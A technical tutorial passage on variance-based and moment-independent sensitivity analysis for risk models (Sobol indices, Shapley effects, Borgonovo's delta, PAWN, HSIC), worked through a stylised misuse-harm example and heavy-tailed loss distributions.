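Becker transformed the dose with functions that keep zero at zero, map a chosen threshold dose to 1, and rise only slowly above that. A plain logarithm is undefined at zero, and it gives a thousandfold change at a harmless level as much weight as one near the legal limit. One of the functions Becker chose is log₂(1 + y/a), where a is the threshold. The misuse example could use the same function with, say, $1 million as the threshold, if nobody cared about differences between smaller losses.

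Fault tree analysts have had this choice of scale for decades. In *A Robust Measure of Uncertainty Importance*, Iman and Hora (1990) discussed the expected reduction in the variance of the top event's frequency and of its logarithm, and found that each measure had advantages and disadvantages. Reporting both requires no extra model runs, because the analyst can take logarithms of the stored outputs. Analysts who report only one should state which scale they used and which decision it serves.

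### Estimating the indices with two matrices

Most models have no exact solution, so analysts estimate the indices by sampling. The usual design has five steps:

1. Draw N random sets of inputs and store them as the rows of a matrix A, with one column per input.
2. Draw another N sets independently and store them as matrix B.
3. For each input i, copy A and replace column i with column i from B. This gives k further matrices.
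4. Run the model on every row of every matrix.
5. Compare the outputs row by row.

The two Monte Carlo draws from the description of the misuse example can serve as one row of A and one row of B:

| Row | Actors | Attempts | Success | Damage | Annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,800 | 7 | 2.5% | $20,000 | $6.3 million |
| B | 600 | 12 | 1.5% | $400,000 | $43.2 million |
| A with B's actors | 600 | 7 | 2.5% | $20,000 | $2.1 million |
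| A with B's attempts | 1,800 | 12 | 2.5% | $20,000 | $10.8 million |
| A with B's success probability | 1,800 | 7 | 1.5% | $20,000 | $3.8 million |
| A with B's damage | 1,800 | 7 | 2.5% | $400,000 | $126 million |

The comparison relies on a general fact: the average squared difference between two independent draws from a distribution is twice its variance. A row of A and its swapped copy share every input except i. Half their average squared difference therefore estimates the variance that remains when all the other inputs are known, which is the numerator of the total index. A row of B and the same swapped copy share only input i, so half their average squared difference estimates the variance that remains when only input i is known. This gives the two formulas published by M. J. W. Jansen:

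Tᵢ ≈ Σ(y from A − y from swapped copy i)² ÷ (2N × Var(Y))

Sᵢ ≈ 1 − Σ(y from B − y from swapped copy i)² ÷ (2N × Var(Y)).

Both are still used. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) uses them because they are numerically more stable than the alternatives, particularly when a model is strongly nonlinear.

The design takes N(k + 2) model runs. With N = 1,000, that is 6,000 runs for the misuse example and 22,000 for a model with 20 inputs. The pesticide team used 2,100 runs to screen 20 inputs. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2020), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, found that the two-matrix design outperformed designs with more matrices.

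Researchers have proposed many other formulas for the same indices, and the results of comparisons between them often depend on the test case. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) compared eight formulas for the total index under randomly drawn test conditions to reduce this dependence. The
test function, the input distributions, the number of inputs (3 to 100) and the number of runs (10 to 1,000) all varied. Jansen's formula was among the best three both at ranking the inputs and at approximating the true values.

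The best formula for estimating a first-order index depends on how large the index is. The classical formula averages the products of paired outputs and subtracts the squared mean. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, found that it works well for indices above 0.4 but poorly for small ones. When the index is small, the two numbers being subtracted are nearly equal, so a slight error in either causes a large relative error in the result. For indices below 0.1, they recommend a formula by Art Owen that needs four sets of model runs instead of two.

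Every estimated index should come with an interval, which the bootstrap provides without further model runs. The computer draws N rows at random from the N already stored, allowing repeats and keeping each row's k + 2 outputs together, and recalculates the indices. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated values gives an approximate 95% interval. If the intervals of two inputs overlap heavily, the analyst shouldn't claim to know which has the larger index.

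### Cheaper routes

When each model run takes minutes or hours, the analyst can fit a surrogate, a fast formula that approximates the model, to a few hundred runs. Applying the two-matrix design to the surrogate then takes almost no computing time. *Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis* (2016) covers two common types, polynomial chaos expansions and Gaussian processes. Surrogates work best when the output changes smoothly and there are not too many inputs. But the indices describe the surrogate, which may have smoothed away a sudden jump that matters for risk.

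The scale of the output also affects the surrogate's accuracy. *Using sparse polynomial chaos expansions for the global sensitivity analysis* (2015) fitted surrogates to a groundwater model's output in its original units and on a logarithmic scale. The surrogates underestimated the standard deviation by 4.7% in the original units and by 2.6% on the logarithmic scale.

An analyst who already has an ordinary Monte Carlo sample may need no new runs. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2026), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, sort the runs by the value of one input and pair each run with the next. The two runs in a pair have almost the same value of that input and independent values of the others, so they can stand in for a row of B and its swapped copy. Sorting the same sample by another input gives that input's index. The advantage is large when there are many inputs. With 99 inputs and 1,000 runs,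 a design that needs separate runs for each input leaves only 10 rows to estimate each index, whereas the sorting method uses all 1,000 runs for each one. *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proves that the estimate converges to the true index as the sample grows. The method gives only first-order indices, so it can't show which inputs are safe to fix.

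### How estimation errors appear

True Sobol indices lie between 0 and 1, and an input's total index is never smaller than its first-order index, but estimates can break both rules. Azzini and colleagues repeated their estimates on the Ishigami function 100 times with small samples. Some first-order estimates for x₃, whose true index is zero, were negative. With the formulas in common use, some first-order estimates for x₂ exceeded the estimated total index, although both true values are 0.44. They propose a pair of symmetrical formulas that never give a first-order estimate above the total and require 2N(k + 1) runs.

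A small negative estimate usually means the true index is close to zero, but a large one means the sample is too small or the formula is unsuitable. Azzini and colleagues showed the effect of the formula by adding 100 to the Ishigami function's output. The constant doesn't change the true indices, but it made the estimates from one widely used first-order formula much worse, because that formula multiplies by the output itself. The constant cancels in Jansen's formulas because they use only differences between outputs.

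The first-order indices can also add up to more than 1. If a model has no interactions, the true sum is exactly 1, so sampling error pushes the estimated sum above 1 about half the time. On the logarithmic scale, a sum of 1.03 for the misuse example would be no cause for concern. In dollars, the true sum is 0.26, so an estimate above 1 would mean the calculation had failed. If the inputs are correlated, the sum can exceed 1 even without sampling error.

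With the usual formulas, these errors shrink at the same slow rate as in Morris's method as the number of runs grows. Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads each input's values evenly over its distribution, lowers the errors somewhat, but Zhang and Chen show that it doesn't change this rate for the standard two-matrix formulas.

Convergence is slowest when a few samples account for most of the variance. In Becker's model of a store for high-level waste, 25 of 3,000 runs (0.83%) accounted for half the variance of the peak dose. The misuse example is more extreme, because half the variance of annual harm in dollars comes from outcomes above $18 billion, which occur about once in 18,600 draws. A sample of 1,000 has only a 5% chance of containing one. An analyst would need about 340 million draws to estimate this variance with a typical error of 10%, but only 200 to estimate the variance of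 the logarithm of harm equally well.

An index is a ratio of two such estimates, so part of the error cancels, but one row with an enormous output can still dominate both. The ranking then depends on which inputs were extreme in that row. The top-ranked input may be the number of actors with one random seed and the damage with another. Bootstrap intervals may not reveal the problem, because they only resample rows already drawn, so a sample with no extreme rows looks misleadingly stable. It is safer to repeat the whole analysis with several seeds and compare the rankings.

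Transforming the output can make the estimates converge when they otherwise would not, as Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues found in numerical experiments (*Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments*, 2014). They also warn against using the results to draw conclusions about the original scale, because Sobol indices change with the transformation. Damage accounts for 60% of the variance on the logarithmic scale but 20% in dollars, so even a precise estimate of the first is a poor estimate of the second. If the damage distribution had a heavy enough tail, its variance would be infinite and the dollar indices wouldn't exist.

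### The objection that variance reflects the analyst's ranges

Critics object that Sobol indices depend on the analyst's choices as much as on the system, because an input with a wide range gets a large share of the variance and the analyst chose the range. Suppose the analyst in the misuse example had given the number of actors a log-standard deviation of 1.6, so that its middle 90% ran from 72 to 13,900 instead of from 190 to 5,200. On the logarithmic scale, the share for actors would rise from 27% to 48% and the share for damage would fall from 60% to 42%, making the number of actors the top driver even though nothing about the attackers had changed.

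Cousin and colleagues found the same effect in a standard model for pricing stock options. When every input was spread evenly between 0 and 1, the dividend yield had the highest total index, at 0.39, and the interest rate had 0.32. Widening the interest rate's range to between 0 and 2 raised its index to 0.73 and lowered the dividend yield's to 0.20. They conclude that the choice of input distributions is "crucial". Four other inputs could be held constant with either range, because their indices stayed below 0.01.

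The usual reply is that an index of uncertainty should depend on the inputs' ranges, because those ranges describe what people know. If experts can't say whether there are 100 actors or 10,000, the number of actors is a major source of doubt. This reply is sound only when someone has defended the ranges with data or a careful elicitation.

Analysts can test how much the ranges matter by recalculating the indices with other plausible distributions. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) measures how far the indices move when the joint distribution of the inputs changes, and *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) does the same for the separate distributions of independent inputs. For a product such as the misuse example, increasing one input's log-standard deviation always raises its own total index and lowers the others'.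 Damage therefore stays the top driver as long as the log-standard deviation of actors is below 1.5, which means a middle 90% narrower than about 85 to 11,800 actors. Someone who disputes the ranking can then argue that the range for actors should be wider.

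## Correlated inputs and Shapley effects

The Sobol indices in the misuse example rest on the assumption that its four inputs are independent. In practice, a high value of one input often comes with a high or low value of another. This correlation changes the output's variance and makes it unclear how to divide that variance among the inputs. Shapley effects divide it using a rule from game theory, but they can assign some of the variance to an input that the model never uses.

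### Why inputs are correlated

A common cause of correlation is that the same person estimated several of the inputs. An expert who is too optimistic about how many people will misuse a technology is probably also too optimistic about how much damage they will do. If the true number of such people is above the expert's median estimate, the true damage is probably above the expert's median estimate for damage too.

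Inputs can also share a cause. A thriving market for stolen data, for example, would attract more actors and raise the damage from each successful attack. In *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs*, Hirono and Goda (2026) point to hierarchical models, in which an uncertain parameter helps determine another input, such as the load on a structure. The parameter and the load are therefore correlated by construction.

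Fitting several inputs to the same data often makes them negatively correlated. Suppose incident records show about 200 successful attacks a year but contain nothing about failed ones. If there were more attempts than the analyst thought, the success probability must be lower, because the product of the two has to match the records.

Correlated inputs are different from dependent failures. In the safeguard example, filter B and monitor C could fail independently on each request even if the analyst's uncertainties about their failure probabilities were strongly correlated, for instance because one team estimated both from the same tests.

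### What correlation does to Sobol indices

When inputs are correlated, the variances of the main effects and interactions may not add up to the output's variance. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, use a model that only adds its inputs to illustrate this. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂, where each input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Holding x₁ fixed and averaging over x₂ gives a main effect of 1.8x₁, because the average of x₂ given x₁ is 0.8x₁. The main effect of x₂ is likewise 1.8x₂. Subtracting both from y leaves −0.8(x₁ + x₂), which looks like an interaction although the model has none. The three terms have variances of 3.24, 3.24 and 2.30, which add up to 8.78, but the variance of y is only 3.6.

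Statisticians have proposed other decompositions, but none is as well established as the original is for independent inputs. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) splits the output's variance into covariance terms, which give indices that sum to 1. Some of these indices can be negative, and Owen and Prieur object that an input the model doesn't use, with an index of zero, would then rank above one it does use. They also note that the conditions for this decomposition exclude even correlated normally distributed inputs. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) relaxes the conditions considerably, though it still excludes perfect functional dependence between inputs.

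First-order and total indices still exist when inputs are correlated, but the total can now be the smaller of the two. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, work through the simplest case, Y = X₁, with a second input X₂ that the formula doesn't contain. Let both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8:

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
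|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 100% | 36% |
| X₂ | 64% | 0% |

Learning X₁ removes all the variance, so its first-order index is 100%. The total index measures the share of the variance that remains when every other input is known. Knowing X₂ removes 0.8² = 64% of the variance, so the total index of X₁ is 36%. The first-order index of X₂, 64%, comes entirely from its correlation with X₁. Each index still has a clear meaning, but neither column adds up to 100% or divides the variance among the inputs.

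### From cooperative games to Shapley effects

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution for cooperative games gives such a division. In a cooperative game, players earn a joint payoff, and we also know what every smaller group would earn. Suppose Ann alone would earn $60, Bob alone $20, and the two together $100. Bob adds $40 if he joins after Ann, and Ann adds $80 if she joins after Bob. The Shapley value is a player's average contribution over all orders of joining, so Ann gets (60 + 80) ÷ 2 = $70 and Bob gets (40 + 20) ÷ 2 = $30.

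Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions. The shares sum to the whole payoff, players who contribute equally to every group get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and each player's share when two games are combined is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games.

In 2014 the statistician Art Owen applied the rule to variance. The players are the model's inputs, and the value of a group u is the share of the output's variance that it explains:

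c(u) = Var(E[Y | inputs in u]) ÷ Var(Y).

With k inputs, the Shapley effect of input i is

Shᵢ = Σ [|u|! (k − |u| − 1)! ÷ k!] × [c(u with i) − c(u)],

where the sum runs over every group u that doesn't contain i, including the empty one, and |u| is the number of inputs in u. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of u come before i. The second is what i adds when it joins them. Knowing more inputs never explains less variance, so no Shapley effect is negative, and the effects always add up to 100%.

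When the inputs are independent, the rule splits every interaction equally among the inputs involved. In the original misuse example, with harm measured in dollars, the Shapley effects are 51.7% for damage, 30.3% for actors and 9.0% for each of the other two inputs. Each effect lies between that input's first-order and total indices, which are 20.4% and 91.6% for damage.

That ordering can fail when inputs are correlated. Iooss and Prieur give the example Y = X₁ + X₂X₃, where each input has variance 1. If the correlation between X₁ and X₃ is between about 0.66 and 0.77, the Shapley effect of X₃ is larger than both of its Sobol indices. A Shapley effect also doesn't show why an input matters, because it mixes the effects of interactions and correlation. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) also notes this limitation.

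### Credit for an unused input

In the case Y = X₁ there are only two orders to average:

| Order | Credit to X₁ | Credit to X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, then X₂ | 100% | 0% |
| X₂, then X₁ | 36% | 64% |
| Average | 68% | 32% |

An input that is absent from the formula therefore gets about a third of the credit, which researchers call "Shapley's joke". In general, if the correlation is ρ, the share is 1 − ρ²/2 for X₁ and ρ²/2 for X₂, so the shares become equal as ρ approaches 1.

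Giving a share to an input that has no effect of its own is a serious flaw if the analyst wants to know how the model works or where to intervene. Suppose X₁ is the number of actors and X₂ is the number of posts about attacks on a web forum. Deleting the posts would not reduce the harm, yet X₂ would rank as a substantial driver. The shares also depend on which inputs the analyst lists. X₁ gets 50% if the list includes one exact copy of it and 33% if the list includes two.

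An analyst deciding what to measure may disagree, because forum posts are easy to count and the analyst could learn a lot about the number of actors from the count. An index of zero would hide this useful source of information. Owen and Prieur defend giving two inputs equal credit in the extreme case where each determines the other exactly, arguing that the output is then a function of either one alone.

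This defence supports giving X₂ some credit, but not 32% specifically. Measuring X₂ alone should remove 64% of the variance, while measuring it when X₁ is already known removes none. The Shapley effect is the average of these two figures. The first-order index is a more direct guide to which input to study first. A Shapley effect is more useful when it is close to zero, because this means that the input matters neither through interactions nor through correlation. Iooss and Prieur recommend using Shapley effects to find inputs to fix. A large effect doesn't show that an input must stay in the model.

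### Proportional marginal effects

Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, propose a division that assigns nothing to inputs the model doesn't use. It values each group of inputs by its total index, the variance that would remain if every input outside the group were known. In the case Y = X₁, the total index is 36% for X₁, 0% for X₂ and 100% for both together. Giving each input its own value leaves 64% to divide. The Shapley rule splits this equally, which again gives 68% for X₁ and 32% for X₂. The proportional rule splits it in the ratio of the inputs' own values, 36 to 0, so X₁ receives the full 100%.

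With more inputs, the method still averages contributions over all orders but gives an order less weight when the groups formed along the way have large values. Herin and colleagues prove that unused inputs get exactly zero and all others get more than zero, if no input is an exact function of the others.

The two rules can also disagree about inputs that the model does use. In one example, Y = X₁ + βX₂ + X₃, and X₂ and X₃ are correlated. With β = 10 and a correlation close to 1, the Shapley effects of X₂ and X₃ are both about 50%, while the proportional marginal effect of X₂ is about 98%. In a model of a robot arm with eight correlated inputs, the length of the first segment ranks first under both rules, with a share of 35% under the Shapley rule and 48% under the proportional one. The length of the third segment ranks fourth under the Shapley rule and seventh under the proportional one.

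The proportional rule's sharper ranking isn't necessarily better. It gives the forum posts zero importance, which is right for planning an intervention but misleading for planning a survey. Herin and colleagues recommend using both measures together, which takes no extra model runs. They say their own testing is still quite limited.

### Estimating Shapley effects

Averaging over every order soon becomes impractical, since 11 inputs have almost 40 million orders. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, use a random sample of orders instead:

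1. Draw a random order of the inputs.
2. Add the inputs to a group one at a time. For each new group, draw one set of values for the inputs outside it, then three sets for the inputs inside it that are consistent with those values.
3. Run the model on the three sets. The variance of the three outputs estimates the group's value.
4. Credit each input with the change in value when it joined.
5. Repeat for m orders, average the credits and divide by the output's variance.

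Step 3 uses the variance left when the inputs outside the group are known. Song and colleagues proved that this gives the same Shapley effects as using the variance that the group explains. The last group contains all the inputs, so its value is the output's variance, which the analyst estimates separately. The method takes 3m(k − 1) model runs, plus those for the output's variance. With 10,000 orders, the misuse example would need 90,000 runs plus perhaps another 10,000 for the variance.

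Later algorithms reuse more of their calculations. In *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects*, Broto, Bachoc and Depecker (2018) estimate the value of each group of inputs once and use it for every input. In a test with ten inputs and 54,000 runs, this was more accurate than using random orders. But the number of groups doubles with each extra input and passes a million at 20. *Computing Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis* (2021) reports a similar reduction in computation, from k! × k to 2ᵏ for k inputs, or from 36 million to about a thousand for ten.

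Step 2 can be the hardest part because it requires draws from the distribution of some inputs given the values of others. Broto and colleagues avoid this by using an existing sample. They pick a stored run, find the few runs with the most similar values for the inputs outside the group, and treat those runs as the draws. One version also reuses the stored outputs, so it needs no new model runs. In their experiments, accuracy was similar to that with exact draws, although close neighbours become scarce when many inputs are outside the group.

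Hirono and Goda study models where it is easy to draw all the inputs together but hard to draw some of them given the rest. They use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which reaches the required distribution through a long series of small random changes. Stopping the series early normally biases the result. To cancel this bias, their method runs two copies of the series, one a step behind the other, and uses the differences between them. The copies share random numbers until they meet. The method also shares random numbers between successive groups, which is meant to make each input's contribution less noisy. The earlier method in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) made fresh draws for each group when the inputs were correlated.

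### Working with correlated inputs

Suppose the number of actors and the damage per success in the misuse example have a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The log-variance of annual harm rises from 3.75 to 3.75 + 2 × 0.5 × 1.0 × 1.5 = 5.25, and the four measures divide it as follows:

| Input | First-order | Total | Shapley | Proportional marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage per success | 76.2% | 32.1% | 54.2% | 62.6% |
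| Actors | 58.3% | 14.3% | 36.3% | 27.8% |
| Attempts per actor | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Success probability | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Sum | 144% | 56% | 100% | 100% |

If the analyst knows why the inputs are correlated, it is usually best to make the cause a separate input. Suppose the strength of the criminal market accounts for half the log-variance of actors and half that of damage, which produces the correlation of 0.5. The model then has five independent inputs, and ordinary Sobol indices apply again. The market, which was missing from the original list of inputs, is the largest driver and accounts for 60% of the log-variance of harm. The remaining uncertainty about damage accounts for 21%, and the remaining uncertainty about actors for 10%. Other splits that fit the same correlation put the market's share between 57% and 76%, so the analyst has to justify the one used.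 If the shared cause is one expert's optimism, the remedy is to consult more experts.

When nobody can separate the causes, the analyst can treat the correlated inputs as a group. Actors and damage together account for 90% of the log-variance, and this figure doesn't depend on any rule for dividing the variance between them. Iooss and Prieur consider grouping unsatisfactory because an analyst may need a figure for each input. When that is needed, Shapley effects are a reasonable summary, provided the first-order and total indices appear beside them.

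Iooss and Prieur applied Shapley effects to a simulation of ultrasonic weld inspection with 11 inputs, seven of them the orientations of the metal's grains in different parts of the weld. An earlier study had treated all the inputs as independent, although the welding process makes neighbouring orientations similar. With the correlations included, three orientations became more important and one became less so. One stiffness coefficient dropped from above 9% to below 3%, even though it wasn't correlated with any other input. Part of the change may come from using Shapley effects instead of the earlier study's total Sobol indices. As a check, Iooss and Prieur fixed the three inputs with the smallest effects, which summed to about 6%, and the output variance fell by 5.3%.

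In the misuse example, wrongly assuming independence would leave the ranking unchanged but understate the risk. With the correlation of 0.5, the median harm is still $10 million, but the mean rises from $65 million to $138 million and the chance of exceeding $500 million doubles from 2.2% to 4.4%. A correlation of −0.5 would lower the mean to $31 million. An analyst who can't estimate a correlation can run the model with several plausible values and report how much the headline estimate changes.

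## Heavy-tailed outputs and measures that do not rest on variance

Sobol indices and Shapley effects divide the output's variance among the inputs, so that variance must be finite and possible to estimate from a sample. Many risk models have heavy-tailed outputs, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than exponentially as the value grows. Such outputs can have infinite variance. Other measures compare either whole distributions or only the parts beyond some limit. The two kinds can rank the same inputs in opposite orders, because the input that drives typical outcomes may have little effect on catastrophes.

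### When the variance is infinite

In the misuse example, the worst 5% of outcomes account for 61% of the expected annual loss. The variance is still finite because the tail is lognormal, so each doubling of the harm divides the chance of exceeding it by a larger factor than the previous doubling did.

A Pareto quantity with a minimum of 1 and exponent α exceeds x with probability x^−α. If α is 1.5, each doubling of x divides that probability by about 2.8, however large x already is. The mean is 3, but the variance is infinite, because outcomes up to a size M contribute 3(√M − 1) to the average of x², and this grows without limit as M increases. The variance is infinite for any exponent of 2 or less, so Sobol indices, which are shares of the variance, do not exist for an output with such a tail.

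Software will still print indices when the output's variance is infinite, because every finite sample has a variance. With a tail exponent of 1.5, the typical sample variance rises about tenfold for every thousandfold increase in runs. In *Fighting the Curse of Sparsity*, Plischke and Borgonovo (2020) tested estimators on a model with only two inputs, whose tails are so heavy that neither has a mean. The variance-based estimates became less reliable as the sample grew.

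Real losses have a ceiling, so their variance must be finite, but this helps little in practice. If the Pareto quantity can't exceed 1 million, half its variance comes from values that occur about once in 140 million draws.

### Borgonovo's delta

Emanuele Borgonovo's delta index measures how much the whole output distribution changes when someone learns an input. Let f(y) be the density of the output, the curve whose area over any range is the probability of that range, and let f(y | X) be its density once input X is known. Then

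δ = ½ × E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | X)| dy ],

where the expectation averages over the possible values of X.

Suppose the output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and an input determines whether it falls in the lower or upper half. Learning the input doubles the density on one half and reduces it to zero on the other. The area between the old and new densities is 1, so delta is half that, 0.5. This halved area is also the largest change that learning the input makes to the probability of any set of outcomes. Here, the probability that the output falls in the lower half changes from 50% to either 100% or 0%.

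Borgonovo (2012), in *A New Uncertainty Importance Measure*, proves that delta lies between 0 and 1, and that all the inputs together have a delta of 1. An input has a delta of zero only if the output is independent of it. The definition also holds for correlated inputs, but an input the model never uses will have a positive delta if it is correlated with one the model does use.

Delta stays the same under a logarithm or any other transformation that keeps outcomes in order, because the transformation changes the outcomes' values but not their probabilities. In the misuse example, delta is 0.36 for damage, 0.19 for actors and 0.09 for each of the other two inputs, whether the output is in dollars or on a logarithmic scale. The first-order Sobol index of damage, however, is 20% on one scale and 60% on the other. Delta is harder to interpret than the Sobol index because a value such as 0.36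 is not a share of any total.

### Estimating delta from runs already made

An analyst can estimate delta from an ordinary Monte Carlo sample. Plischke, Borgonovo and Smith, in *Estimating Global Sensitivity Statistics from Given Data*, sort the runs by the value of one input and split them into classes of equal size. They estimate the output's density within each class and in the whole sample, take half the area between the two densities, and average over the classes. Repeating these steps with the same runs sorted by another input gives that input's delta.

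They applied this to a NASA risk model of a lunar mission with 872 uncertain inputs. Processing 65,536 stored runs took about ten minutes on a personal computer. A design with separate runs for each input would have needed about 230 million runs.

Estimates of delta are biased upwards for inputs that don't matter, because two estimated densities never match exactly and the absolute differences between them can't cancel. Suppose an analyst splits 1,000 runs into ten classes by an input with no effect, and uses a histogram in which each of ten bars holds a tenth of all the runs. A class of 100 should have 10 runs in each bar, but chance will often put 7 or 13 in a bar. The estimated delta is then about 0.11, which is higher than the true delta of the success probability in the misuse example. With 10,000 runs, the estimate would still be about 0.04.

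Plischke and colleagues reduce the bias by ignoring any class that a statistical test finds not significantly different from the whole sample, and by using the bootstrap to estimate and subtract the remaining bias. As a simple check, the analyst can add a dummy input that the model doesn't use. Its estimated delta shows how large a value can arise by chance, which helps the analyst decide how strict to make the test.

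Heavy tails can also make estimates of delta inaccurate, even though delta itself always exists. In Plischke and Borgonovo's two-input test, the true values were 0.31 and 0.46, but an estimator that smoothed the sample into density curves failed to recover them. Their own estimator, which uses cumulative distributions bounded between 0 and 1, did recover them. Taking logarithms before estimating the densities can also improve the estimate, and it doesn't change the true value of delta.

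### PAWN and HSIC

The PAWN index, which Francesca Pianosi and Thorsten Wagener published in 2015, uses cumulative distributions instead of densities. The analyst divides an input's range into intervals, plots the output's cumulative distribution for the runs in each interval, and records the largest vertical gap between that curve and the curve for all runs. PAWN is the mean, median or maximum of these gaps. Like delta, it stays the same when the analyst takes logarithms of the output.

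A gap measures only the change in the chance of falling below some threshold, so it is never larger than the half-area in delta. If an input confines the output to the lower half of its range, as in the example above, the gap and the half-area are both 0.5. If an input confines the output to the middle half, the half-area is still 0.5 but the gap is 0.25. PAWN with the mean therefore gives less weight than delta to inputs that narrow the output without shifting it.

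HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, compares runs in pairs, scoring how similar the two input values are and how similar the two outputs are. The scoring function, called a kernel, is usually a bell curve that gives 1 for identical values and almost 0 for distant ones. HSIC is in effect the covariance between the two sets of scores, so it is large when runs with similar inputs also have similar outputs. An extreme output scores almost 0 against every other output, however far away it is, so it can't dominate the result. But the analyst has to choose the width of the bell curve, and taking logarithms of the output changes the scores. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of runs. Plischke and Borgonovo could compute HSIC for only about 7,000 runs, compared with 65,536 for the other measures.

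### Where the rankings disagree

Importance measures sometimes disagree because an input changes the spread of the output but not its mean. In a version of the Ishigami function that Borgonovo tested, the third input had a first-order Sobol index of 0.02 and a delta of 0.28. The second input had the highest delta, and the first had the highest Sobol indices.

Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, found a similar difference in a ten-input model of the strength of metals. All the measures ranked the same input first, and it alone explained about 70% of the variance. Sobol indices and Shapley effects ranked input 3 second, but delta ranked input 7 second. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation, because their delta estimates broadly agreed with a calculation that used ten million runs.

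Estimation error is a more likely explanation for another published disagreement. Borgonovo applied delta to a fault tree with seven lognormal inputs. Delta ranked input 6 first (0.20), then input 5 (0.18) and input 2 (0.17), while the Sobol indices ranked input 2 first. Both measures agreed on the four least important inputs. All seven inputs have the same relative uncertainty and the output is close to lognormal, so delta should rank the inputs roughly by how strongly the output responds to each. With every input at its mean, a 1% rise in input 2 raises the output by 0.75%, compared with 0.62% for input 6 and 0.55% for input 5. Delta should therefore also rank input 2 first, and the published order probably reflects errors in densities fitted to samples of 1,000.

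In *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index*, Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2019) computed PAWN thousands of times while varying the number of runs, the number of intervals, the random seed and the summary statistic. One test function had six inputs that acted only through interactions and ten with no influence. The PAWN values of the two groups overlapped by 75–95%, compared with at most 4% for the total Sobol index. Even with favourable settings, the PAWN overlap was 35–90%. This overlap is a serious weakness for screening, although Puy and colleagues still see a role for such measures when outputs have long tails.

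Another of their tests shows that two measures can disagree without either being wrong. The output is the ratio of two skewed inputs, each with a total Sobol index of 0.546. PAWN ranks the numerator first. Pianosi and Wagener saw this as an advantage of PAWN, but Puy and colleagues reply that a tie is correct if the question is about variance.

HSIC has had fewer such tests. In a benchmark model of radiation doses from buried nuclear waste, Plischke and Borgonovo found that HSIC and the other measures together identified two key inputs, a groundwater velocity and a flow rate, but did not all rank the same one first.

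### The driver of typical outcomes and the driver of catastrophes

Suppose that harm, in millions of dollars, is the product of two independent factors. One is Pareto with a minimum of 1 and an exponent α of 1.5, and the other is lognormal with a median of 1 and a log-standard deviation of 1. The logarithm of the Pareto factor has a variance of 1/α², or 0.444, and the logarithm of the lognormal factor has a variance of 1. The Pareto factor therefore supplies 31% of the variance of log harm (0.444 of 1.444), and the lognormal factor supplies the other 69%.

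The extreme losses behave differently. If the lognormal factor has the value L, harm exceeds a large limit h when the Pareto factor exceeds h/L, which has probability (L/h)^1.5. Averaging over L gives

P(harm > h) ≈ E[L^1.5] × h^−1.5 = 3.08 × h^−1.5.

Breiman's lemma applies when a loss is the product of two independent factors, one of which has a Pareto-like tail with exponent α. The other must be non-negative, and its (α + ε)th power must have a finite mean for some ε > 0. The second factor then multiplies the chance of an extreme loss by a constant, and only the Pareto factor determines how fast that chance falls as the loss threshold rises.

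Fixing each factor at its median in turn shows the effect:

| | Harm above $10 million | Above $100 million | Above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors uncertain | 8.7% | 1 in 325 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Lognormal factor fixed | 3.2% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Pareto factor fixed | 3.3% | 1 in 58,000 | 1 in 17 billion |

The two factors matter about equally to the chance of a $10 million loss. Fixing the lognormal factor cuts the chance of a $1 billion loss to a third of its original value, while fixing the Pareto factor makes such a loss practically impossible.

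Delta doesn't reveal this, because outcomes with a total probability of 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to it, however harmful they are. Delta is about 0.56 for the lognormal factor and 0.19 for the Pareto factor, so it ranks them in the same order as the log-variance does.

### Measures aimed at the tail

If a decision depends on whether harm exceeds a limit, the analyst can apply delta to that yes-or-no outcome, as *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) proposes. The index is the average change in the chance of exceeding the limit when an input becomes known. With a limit of $100 million, it is 0.55 percentage points for the Pareto factor and 0.34 for the lognormal factor. An input that alone determined whether harm exceeded the limit would score 0.61 percentage points. The paper pairs this index with a second one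 that covers only the runs beyond the limit, because an input can have no effect on whether a failure happens and still affect how bad it is.

The chance of exceeding a limit also depends on the distributions the analyst chose. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2012) measures how much that chance changes when an input's distribution changes. The method can reuse the model runs that estimated the original probability, so it needs no new ones. In the Pareto example, lowering the exponent from 1.5 to 1.3 multiplies the chance of exceeding $100 million by 1.9 and the chance of exceeding $1 billion by 3. Raising the lognormal factor's log-standard deviation from 1 to 1.2 multiplies both chances by about 1.6. An error in the exponent therefore matters more for higher limits, where there are usually the fewest data to check it.

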